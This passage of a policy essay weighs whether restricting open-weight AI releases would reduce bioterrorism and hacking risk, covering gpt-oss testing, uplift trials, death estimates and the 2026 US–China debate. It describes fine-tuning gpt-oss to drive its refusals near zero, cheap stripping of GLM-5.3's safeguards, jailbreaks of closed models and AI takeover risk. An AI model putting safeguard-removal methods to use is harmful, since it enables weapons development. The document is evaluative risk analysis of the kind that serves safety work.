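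The comparison with Aum is limited, partly because a failed training run doesn't poison anyone or produce a smell that neighbours might report. A group can also copy published code, test its model within minutes and start again, paying only for the chip time, and commercial AI models can now do much of the programming. Aum also eventually produced a weapon that killed people. Its record is a reason to add years to the waits in the table for a group without experienced staff, but one case isn't enough to estimate how many.

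### Specialised biological models

Pilz and colleagues note that models that handle only biological data can take far less compute to train than the large general-purpose models discussed so far. The first version of AlphaFold took about 10^20 operations, a thousandth of what GPT-3 needed. They expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general models, but think small specialised ones could also significantly help someone developing a biological weapon.

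Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in February 2025, is one of the largest models of this type. It learned from about 9 trillion letters of DNA and can predict the effects of mutations and write new sequences. The larger version has 40 billion parameters, and by the rule of thumb used for V4-Pro, training it took about 2 × 10^24 operations. That is about 1/250 of the computing used to train Grok 4, which Epoch AI listed in mid-2026 as the largest known training run. On Denain and Wu's assumptions, training this version of Evo 2 would cost between $3 million and $12 million, roughly the range of Conti's campaigns.

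The developers trained the model without data on viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, so that it would be bad at working with such viruses. Outside researchers later restored part of the missing ability.

A restriction that applied only to models above a certain size or level of general ability would miss models like Evo 2. To cover them, the rule would need a separate threshold for biology. Even then, an academic team could probably build something similar within a year or two, as the AlphaFold 2 case suggests. Training cost is a much weaker barrier for these models than for frontier language models.

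Specialised models are mainly a concern when the user is already an expert. A chatbot can explain its answers to a beginner, but a DNA model produces sequences and scores that mean little to anyone without training, and making a living organism from a sequence takes much more work.

### Laboratories that keep up with one another

Companies with billions of dollars can match a competitor's model within weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, just over two weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* found both models far above the previous trend, in which the length of hacking tasks the best models could reliably complete doubled every 4.7 months.

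AISI tested both models on six tasks that would take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and solved the sixth after AISI lifted a limit on the length of its work. On the 32-step simulated network attack, Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts.

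OpenAI had a model comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview within two weeks, too soon to have copied it. The two companies had been working in parallel with similar chips, methods and amounts of money. Companies with much less computing power follow some months later. In 2025, MiniMax and Z.ai together spent less than a tenth as much as Anthropic on computing, and Epoch AI doubts that clever methods and distillation can fully make up for a gap that large.

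More companies will train models at any given level of capability as doing so gets cheaper. Epoch AI expects about 30 models trained with more than 10^26 operations to exist by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Under a general restriction on open-weight releases, there would be many more sets of private weights to steal. A group with $1 million would probably get a copy stolen from the least careful of these companies before it could afford to train a comparable model itself.

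## Biological weapons: the gpt-oss release and an estimate of deaths

Most of the evidence so far concerns hacking, where criminals already get plenty of help from commercial services. In biology, a single attack with a contagious virus could kill millions of people. Developers of closed models also guard against requests for help with such an attack more strictly than against almost anything else, which is why jailbreaks for biology take so much longer to find. Open-weight releases should therefore make more difference in biology than in hacking, provided the models give real help.

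### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version in August 2025. Because it could not recall the models after release, it first tried to find out what an attacker could turn the larger one into. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability in biology, chemistry or hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. OpenAI counts a model as High in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in making known biological threats.

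*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests. It assumes an attacker who has technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Conti or Aum Shinrikyo could have afforded that budget, but hardly any of the terrorist plots in Zhang's figures cost as much.

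The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward gpt-oss for complying with harmful requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without making it less capable. They then trained it to solve biology problems with a web browser. Some of the problems required gpt-oss to find errors that OpenAI's closed model o3 had inserted into published laboratory protocols.

OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, as a stand-in for what someone could get by jailbreaking a closed model. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and did worse on OpenAI's other biology tests. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols. On four more tests, run with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with browsing.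 It also did worse than o3 at hacking.

OpenAI had rated o3 below High, and its Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss was below High too. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already matched or nearly matched the unmodified gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues wrote that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability but that its marginal risk was minimal.

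They admitted that they had not fine-tuned the rival open models. This made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, so it doesn't weaken their conclusion. The choice of o3 as a yardstick is more doubtful. In 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt saw perhaps a 35 percent chance that o3, used skilfully, could substantially help amateurs make biological weapons. If it could, a model about as good as o3 might also have been too dangerous. Zhang cites a more general warning from David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

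### A baseline that moves

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI's test was "based on a moving target" and had no outside oversight. The first objection is a good criticism of the comparison with other open models, but a weaker one of the High threshold, which does not rise when a competitor releases a model.

The comparison also lets the least careful developer set the standard for everyone. Within weeks of the gpt-oss release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable evaluations, according to Özcan and colleagues. Those models then became part of the baseline for the next company's test.

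Small steps add up quickly. Suppose every developer refuses to publish a model that would raise the risk by more than 5 percent above the level that existing open models have created. If twenty releases each raise it by exactly 5 percent, the risk ends up at 1.05^20, or about 2.7 times where it began, and every release has passed. (The 5 percent is invented.)

In November 2026, the American company Reflection AI published the weights of its first open model, Beam. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares it with twelve other open models, including Kimi K3 and gpt-oss-120b, which had earlier been the model under examination and was now part of the baseline. The table gives scores on four written biology tests from SecureBio. Typical specialists scored at or below the figure in the expert column, usually on questions from their own field.

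| Test | Experts | Beam | Best open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| Virology | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Work with human pathogens | 31% | 61% | 61% (Beam) |
| Advanced research problems | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |

All thirteen models beat the experts on the pathogen test, and the lowest-scoring model got 48.3 percent. SecureBio has a set of high-risk biology requests that a model should refuse. Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77 percent of them, Beam 65 percent and gpt-oss 61 percent, while none of the other ten models refused more than 36 percent.

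Reflection AI rated Beam's effect on the risk of biological weapons as "Limited", partly because of "the wide existing availability of comparable capability". That is a reasonable way to assess one more release, but it isn't evidence about the effect of a general restriction, which would have prevented the publication of Kimi K3 too.

Reflection AI also ran a small trial in which 20 people with no scientific education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. An expert graded the plans, and nobody did any laboratory work. The Beam users averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi users 6.6, but 17 of the 20 participants scored zero and one Kimi user scored 56. The company concluded that neither model gave novices material help.

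The trial doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it had no group working without AI. The many zeros suggest that most beginners make no progress in five hours. But the danger comes from the rare person who succeeds, and a trial of twenty people is too small to show how rare such people are.

### What models add in a laboratory

The best evidence on physical laboratory work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with no instruction except on safety.

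Participants attempted five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its known genetic sequence, such as growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

AI seemed to help somewhat with the individual steps. The AI group had a higher success rate at growing cells, 69 percent versus 55 percent, and typically succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the other group. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, and the models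 often gave wrong DNA sequences.

This result rules out a huge effect but not a smaller one that would still be worrying. The researchers had expected 40 percent of the AI group and 19 percent of the other group to finish the central tasks. So few people did that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

The models had their safety classifiers switched off, which makes the trial more informative about open-weight models. One of them was o3, which the fine-tuned gpt-oss roughly matched, so a novice with gpt-oss would probably have gained little in a laboratory in 2025. The trial is much weaker evidence about a novice with Kimi K3. An attacker would also have to do much that the participants did not, since the researchers provided the laboratory and the materials, and nobody had to combine the tasks into one project.

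AI helps beginners far more with tasks done at a computer. The trial that Zhang described, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The widely quoted figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose about three and a half times. On SecureBio's pathogen test, novices scored 10 percent without AI and 41 percent with it, which is above the usual expert score of 31 percent. However, answering correctly doesn't show that they could carry out the work.

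Other kinds of trials have also produced conflicting results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which Anthropic measured a 2.53-fold improvement with Claude Opus 4 and a 1.70-fold improvement with the smaller Sonnet 4. In the paper's own trial, from July 2026, 527 teams played attackers seeking chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and 67 experts judged the results. The help from AI was below the study's danger threshold overall, slightly above it for radiological weapons, and least worrying for biological weapons.

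Beginners may also be the wrong people to test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that people with basic university training in biology could gain more, because they can ask precise questions and recognise bad answers. Zhang's radicalised microbiology student would be such a person. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed how much AI helped, but they could check this only for growing cells, and nearly all their participants were beginners.

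### Greenblatt's estimate

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. Greenblatt's *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* (2025) estimates that if companies published the weights of models that could do this, about 100,000 people a year would die in expectation. In most years nobody would die, but there would be a small chance of a pandemic.

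Greenblatt starts from COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people, and thinks that such models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". The multiplication gives

30 million × 0.1% = 30,000 deaths a year

which is less than a third of his total. To reach 100,000, the extra chance would have to be about 0.33 percent, or the average pandemic would have to kill 100 million people at 0.1 percent. He does say that the worst pandemics could be far deadlier than the typical one, and that one attack might inspire others, so the two figures aren't contradictory. But a reader who takes his stated inputs literally should use a number nearer 30,000.

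A commenter on the essay compared the estimate with the historical record. Epidemics and pandemics killed an average of 0.0287 percent of the world's population each year between 1900 and 2023, which would be about 2.4 million people a year at today's population. An extra 100,000 deaths would raise that figure by about 4 percent.

Greenblatt calls the estimate quite uncertain, because it depends on how many at least slightly competent bioterrorists exist. To produce the 0.33 percent, AI would have to add only 0.033 percentage points to each one's chance of starting a pandemic if ten tried each year, but 3.3 points if one tried every ten years. Both rates are invented for illustration. No laboratory trial measures how many people would try or how much AI would add to their chance of starting a pandemic. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* argues for making such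 calculations anyway, because they show which premises experts disagree on.

The 100,000 deaths are also relative to a world in which nobody publishes such models and closed models have high-quality safeguards against helping with biological weapons. The situation in 2025 was different, and Greenblatt noted that companies had deployed o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4 without such safeguards, although he couldn't confidently rule out that these models gave substantial help.

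Safeguards on biology have improved since then, but unevenly. According to *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026), the US Government Accountability Office reported on November 18, 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked. The article's examples are bombings and strikes on the electrical grid, which developers guard against less closely than biological attacks, so they are only weak evidence that the same services would help with a virus.

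### Why Greenblatt would not campaign against such releases

Greenblatt thinks that 100,000 deaths a year would outweigh the ordinary economic benefits of publishing the weights. At $1 million to $10 million per death, they would cost between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year, and he doubts that open release adds that much to the economy.

But he worries more about future AI systems escaping human control, a risk he puts at roughly 30 percent. He thinks open-weight models reduce this risk a little, because outside researchers can study and retrain them and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. He expects takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20 percent of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. On his estimates, if open models reduced those deaths by one part in 16,000, that would offset a year of the deaths they cause.

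Most of the disagreement about his conclusion is about that number. If the expected deaths from such causes were a thousand times lower, open models would have to reduce them by about 6 percent to break even, which is much harder to believe. Greenblatt also says the case for open weights would be much weaker if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models.

His other reasons are political. Open-weight models are popular with important groups, so people worried about losing control of AI would seriously harm their political standing by opposing them. Some people want to fight early releases to set a precedent against more dangerous ones, but he doubts this would achieve much. He also guesses that large companies and governments won't want to publish models that are far more capable.

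He is not arguing for publishing. He calls the deaths "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit and wants companies to keep the safety promises they have made. He would probably oppose releasing models that could greatly speed up AI research, or that could copy themselves and survive without human help. He thinks the case against release would also be stronger for models that could speed up the development of new biological weapons.

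He also recommends measures that would reduce deaths whatever happens to the weights. Companies that make DNA to order could screen their orders and customers much more carefully, which he thinks could remove most of the risk from models that help amateurs. Developers could leave virology out of the training data, which he guesses would cut the risk by a factor of two or three. OpenAI tried a milder version of this, with discouraging results. It filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and halved several other biology datasets, yet Wallace and colleagues found gpt-oss about as good at biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability without that reduction.

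### How many deaths a restriction would avert

Greenblatt's estimate can be extended to a general restriction by allowing for the other routes. As an illustration,

deaths averted = (1 − s) × h × D

where h is the number of deaths a year that open releases would cause, s is the share of the danger that comes from people who would find equal help elsewhere, and D is the number of years until another route opens to the rest. Greenblatt's assumption of well-guarded closed models sets s close to zero, at least until someone steals a model or builds one.

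| h | s | D | Expected deaths averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.9 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.2 | 3 | 240,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.9 | 1 | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 3 | 72,000 |

The first two rows use the same estimate of the danger but differ by a factor of 24, so people who agree about how harmful these models are can still disagree about whether a restriction is worth imposing.

Nobody has measured any of the three inputs. The figure for h is one person's judgement. In 2025 Greenblatt knew of more formal models based on surveys of experts, but believed they were not yet public. Estimating s would require knowing who the would-be attackers are and what each would do after a refusal. Testers can measure how long a jailbreak takes, but not whether a terrorist would persist that long. A group with $1 million might wait two to five years to train its own general model, which suggests a range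 for D, but a leak could end the wait at any time. Specialised biological models could arrive sooner, though mainly for experts.

The share s should also be weighted by danger rather than by number of people. In a group of one trained virologist and a thousand beginners, if the virologist is as dangerous as all the beginners combined and could use a stolen login, then s is about a half, even if none of the beginners could obtain the capability without open weights.

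For a restriction that began now, h would have to exclude the help that Kimi K3, Beam and other published models already give. That lowers h, perhaps by a lot, since these models beat experts on written tests. But Greenblatt expects deaths to rise as models improve, so later releases could still add many deaths. If the average pandemic killed 30 million people, a restriction that averted 240,000 expected deaths would have a 0.8 percent chance of preventing a pandemic and would otherwise have no visible effect.

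### Whether small attacks would come first

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks that governments can wait to act. His *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026) argues that democracies are very reluctant to prepare for disasters but react strongly, often too strongly, once one has begun. He concludes that campaigners should use their influence only on threats that give no early warning. He counts a takeover by superintelligent AI among these, because such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready.

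Alexander argues that most bioterrorists are very bad at killing people. The median number of deaths in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so that an anthrax mailing kills two people instead of one. He expects the government to panic at that point and ban open-weight models, long before anyone can wipe out a town.

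He concedes an objection, which is that bioterrorism is so rare and AI progress so fast that nobody might attempt an attack in the short time between the two levels. If attempts occur independently at an average of λ a year, and the interval lasts T years, the chance of at least one attempt is

1 − e^(−λT)

To illustrate with invented rates, if the interval is one year, one attempt every two years gives a 39 percent chance of a warning, and three attempts a year give a 95 percent chance. Alexander replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone would alarm people enough. More frequent attacks help his argument only if the extra attempts come early and fail.

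A warning also works only if people recognise it, and the police might never learn that an attacker had used an open-weight model on a private machine. The public record doesn't clearly support Alexander's prediction of panic either. No government banned open weights in response to the deadly attacks that Tech Against Terrorism linked to AI assistance. But those were mostly conventional attacks, and anthrax would probably frighten people more. The US government can also act fast when it is alarmed, as it did when it forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable within a day of hearing about a modest jailbreak.

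A ban would also come too late for any model already published. This would be tolerable if those models gave only slight help, as in Alexander's anthrax example, but much worse if stronger ones had come out while investigators were still working out what had happened. An attack that warned governments could also encourage more attacks. Greenblatt suggests that a few well-publicised incidents could give other people the idea, as happens with mass shootings in the United States.

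### Predictions about the first major attack

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a much larger attack. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions. Stephen Casper, whose work on safeguards for open-weight models came up earlier, wrote it with Juelich and two others.

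Casper told Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, that he expects a major event to involve biology, chemistry or hacking, and to result from either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards. The group defines a major event as a terrorist incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, thresholds it took from existing AI laws.

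The two anthrax deaths in Alexander's example would fall far below that threshold, so governments might get the warning Alexander expects before any attack large enough for Casper to count. An attack would prove Casper wrong if the terrorists had trained the model themselves or had got past a closed model's strong safeguards.

But Casper's prediction groups open-weight models with poorly guarded closed models, which would remain available even if a general restriction stopped everyone from publishing weights. If the first major attacker turned out to have used an open-weight model, investigators would still have to ask whether a poorly guarded closed model would have worked just as well. In biology, they could partly test this by sending the attacker's requests to the closed models that were on sale at the time.

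## Rules that bind only some: the 2026 US debate over Chinese open-weight models

A single government would probably write any restriction on open-weight releases, so the rule would not bind every developer in the world. It would also take effect after companies had already published many capable models. In July 2026, US officials discussed several such measures against Chinese open-weight models.

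### What US officials discussed

Moonshot's Kimi K3 prompted the debate when it came close to the best American models at a fraction of their price. On July 21, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, though Axios pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* that the US had no detailed safety standards for its own models yet. Within days, according to Uren (2026) in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, White House science adviser Kratsios accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, and Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". American companies need a licence to sell controlled technology to a company on the Entity List.

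Some officials also suggested export controls on Chinese open models, according to Tech Policy Press, and the press reported that American companies might be banned from using them. Most of these ideas were responses to distillation and commercial competition, and keeping dangerous capabilities from criminals was at best a secondary aim.

### The industry letter

Microsoft organised an open letter against restrictions, dated July 24. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies among the signatories, including NVIDIA and Amazon. Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but later did, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. The signatories argue that American leadership depends more on a strong open ecosystem than on any one frontier model (Microsoft, 2026).

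The signatories also argued that openness can make AI safer. Intruders can breach closed models, users can misuse them, and the models can fail in ways that outsiders don't notice. Relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, they argued, whereas many researchers can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. They defended distillation as a common technique that policymakers shouldn't confuse with theft.

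The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview and the intrusion at Hugging Face both support the warning about closed models, but neither made a frontier model's weights public. The argument about safeguards is weaker when the user is hostile, because researchers can improve an open model's safeguards but can't make a criminal install them.

### Amodei's reply

Anthropic didn't sign. Critics, including the White House AI adviser David Sacks, accused it of using safety to protect its business. Uren cites an unnamed source close to the Trump administration who said the top labs, or groups allied with them, ask officials for a ban every few months.

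Dario Amodei answered on July 27 that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wrote that banning American businesses from using them would do nothing about misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

He is right about this. Barring Airbnb from using GLM-5.3 would not change a ransomware gang's chance of obtaining it. The ban could make matters slightly worse by taking such models away from defenders. Hugging Face, for example, needed GLM-5.2 to investigate an intrusion into its own systems. Amodei also conceded that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition.

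He proposed three other measures: tighter controls on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. His main concern is that an authoritarian government might build more powerful AI than the US has. He says this danger doesn't depend on whether the weights are open, and that the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret for its army. Chip controls mostly address that concern, while testing is his main measure against terrorists and criminals.

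The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) that a rich laboratory can afford testing more easily than a small open-source team. The firm considers Amodei's support for exempting less capable models a genuine attempt to address this, but doesn't think AI companies should set the thresholds alone.

### The House chairs' report

On November 20, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation into the use of Chinese models by Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. They found such models throughout the American economy, often in places that were hard to trace.

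The chairs compared the situation with Huawei and ZTE, whose network equipment Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. They expect models to be harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the twelve recommendations. The chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want an American open-weight initiative, a standard for where models come from, systematic evaluation of Chinese models, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the AI components in a product.

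Most of this concerns dependence on China and would not affect what rogue actors can download. Evaluating Chinese models could help defenders learn sooner what attackers can now do. The American open-weight initiative could help attackers by releasing another strong model that criminals could use too, unless its developers left out the dangerous abilities.

On misuse, the chairs write that anyone can strip GLM-5.3's safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing, and that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in hacking. For the second claim, they cite Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview after five months. Five months is within AISI's range of four to seven months, so the finding hardly shows that the lag has collapsed.

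According to public reports, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October, using a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This is a rare public example of an attack linked to a model with published weights, and no rule for American businesses would have affected it. A restriction on publishing weights might not have stopped it either, since DeepSeek also offers its models as a service.

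### Whether China is closing its models

China could restrict Chinese developers far more effectively than the US could. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, writes that the Chinese government can certainly stop its companies from releasing weights, by legal or other means. He infers that the government didn't consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

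Open releases bring Chinese companies attention, investment and staff, and may bring business to Chinese cloud services. These companies have few advanced chips and struggle to serve customers while training new models, but customers who download a model run it on chips the developer doesn't have to supply. Webster thinks hacking threats to China's own interests are more likely to turn the government against open releases than fear of dissidents, whom it can already monitor closely.

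By July the Chinese government was at least considering limits on overseas access. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had discussed them with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI. On October 16, China published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology but not access through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

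The state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) says China's draft export controls would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) says the draft would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws.

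How much this would affect rogue actors depends on how officials read those terms. They could stop releases like GLM-5.3 if they counted any general model that can write exploits, but such releases would continue if they counted only purpose-built hacking tools. The draft also offers automatic licences for open-source releases, and a state-linked media account said on October 22 that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered to publish models for use abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Public comment on the draft closed on November 15.

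Uren suspected in July that the golden age of open-weight releases was ending, but Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. The House Homeland Security Committee found that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, but a criminal can ignore a licence. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta's open-weight models, which the Chinese military allegedly used although the licence prohibited it.

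### Where a rule could act

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls can still work, but "only at the right chokepoints". A government could try to control open-weight models at five points, and each would affect different rogue actors.

| Point of control | Rogue actors it would affect | Rogue actors it would miss |
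|---|---|---|
| Developers, before release | Everyone who relies on downloading models | Anyone who can use a model from a country without the rule |
| Hosting sites | Unskilled people looking for ready-made versions | Anyone with a copy, a torrent link or access to a foreign site |
| Cloud providers | Individuals and small groups renting hardware for large models | Groups with their own chips, stolen cloud accounts or a foreign provider, and users of small models |
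| Chip sales | Few directly, but there may be fewer strong models to download later | Anyone running a model that is already public |
| Users | People who openly sell altered models | Anyone willing to break the law in private |

Stopping a release is the only measure that affects every rogue actor at once, but a government can stop only the developers it has authority over. Lawfare noted that Z.AI released GLM-5.2 under an open licence the day after the US forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos 5. An American rule on biology would have the same problem. If it had stopped Reflection AI from publishing Beam, rogue actors could still have used Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, at least one of which beat Beam on three of SecureBio's four tests.

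American law is also unsettled. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as constitutionally protected speech and recommends building speech protections into any licensing system. The government had a framework for testing leading models but hadn't published it by mid-October, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

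The timing of tests matters more for open models than for closed ones. Anthropic supported a version of a Massachusetts bill that would require independent tests every six months for catastrophic risks. If a test found a danger in a closed model, the developer could withdraw the model or add safeguards, but if the weights were already public, the result could only serve as a warning.

Hosting sites such as Hugging Face could remove versions of open models that people have altered so they refuse no requests. This would inconvenience someone like Zhang's microbiology student, who couldn't alter a model without help. A site can easily recognise an exact copy of a banned file, but uploaders can make a copy harder to recognise by renaming it or by fine-tuning or compressing the model, which changes the file.

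The government could go further and make hosts check the identity of everyone who downloads a model. Just Security objects that export controls of this kind would destroy open access and do little about domestic misuse. The Biden administration's January 2025 export rule covered the weights of some closed models but exempted published ones, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*.

The most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, according to Webster, so most small groups would have to rent it from a cloud provider. The provider could check who its customers are. If it runs the model for them, it could also look for signs of an attack in their requests, though it would see much less if it only rented out the chips.

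Export law may not be the right way to require such checks. US regulators have classified cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, according to the Harvard Law Review. Congress could require them in a separate law, but providers in other countries wouldn't have to follow it. Cloud companies are probably still best placed to limit misuse of the large models that are already public. They will matter less if smaller models, which run on cheaper hardware, become good enough for serious attacks.

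Mishcon de Reya regards computing power as the only realistic thing to regulate, because chips are scarce and physically traceable, while copying software costs almost nothing. This is a good argument about training frontier models, which takes tens of thousands of chips, but not about running them, since a gang needs only a few dozen. Export controls on chips would therefore affect rogue actors mainly by leaving Chinese companies with weaker models to publish.

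Even that effect is uncertain. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, is on the Entity List but still trained GLM-5.3, a model that can write working browser exploits. It might have trained a better model with more American chips. Amodei describes chip smuggling as rampant, and companies that can't buy enough chips can reduce the computing they need by distilling American models.

A ban on using certain models would mostly restrain law-abiding people, and the police couldn't easily detect someone running one on a private machine. It could still help against people who sell access to altered models, since they have to advertise. A ban on business use might also reduce Chinese developers' income and delay their next models. But the House chairs say these companies already sustain heavy losses with state support, so losing American customers might not stop them.

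### Copies that already exist

None of these rules can recall a published model such as GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro. Even a rule that stopped every new release tomorrow would leave rogue actors with today's open models and deny them only future improvements.

The benefit would start small and grow. Suppose that open models are L months behind the frontier when the releases stop, and that the length of the hacking tasks the best closed models can complete doubles every d months. After t months, the best closed models can complete tasks longer than those the old open models can manage by a factor of

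2^((t + L) / d)

If L and d are both six months, which roughly matches recent estimates, the factor is 2 when the rule starts, 8 after one year and 32 after two. A government that judged the rule after three months would see little benefit.

The formula's later figures are probably too large. People can fine-tune old models, give them better software tools and train them on answers from newer closed ones. A much newer model could also leak at any time. Cheaper chips would let more people run the old models, so some rogue actors would gain new capabilities even if no developer ever published another model.

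Old models become less useful for hacking as defenders fix flaws, but they may not become less useful for making a virus. If a published model gave beginners decisive help with a pandemic virus, a later restriction would do little to reduce that danger.

### What an international agreement would need

Amodei accepts that mandatory testing would work only if it were global, and that "even the CCP would need to be on board". An agreement would have to include every country with developers above the threshold, because a model published in one country is available in all of them. Governments would also need to agree on which models are too dangerous to publish, which tests to use, and what to do if a developer published one anyway.

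Governments would have little trouble detecting violations of an agreement to restrict open-weight releases. Publishing a model is harder to hide than training one, since a release is useless unless people can find it. But by the time other governments noticed and complained, thousands of people might have downloaded the weights. The agreement would therefore need to prevent releases, so each government would have to inspect models before publication and trust the others to do the same.

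Amodei thinks limited cooperation with China on preventing biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too. This hope is reasonable, since a pandemic would cross borders and no government would benefit from a terrorist starting one. Webster notes that Xi Jinping encouraged open source in his July speech on AI but also called for security and controllability, and ended by urging better measures against loss of control.

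A rule limited to biology would also burden Chinese companies less than a general restriction, because they could keep publishing models for programming and office work. But separating biology from those uses might be hard, as OpenAI found when it filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data. Negotiators would also have to decide what to do about the thirteen open models that already beat experts on SecureBio's pathogen test.

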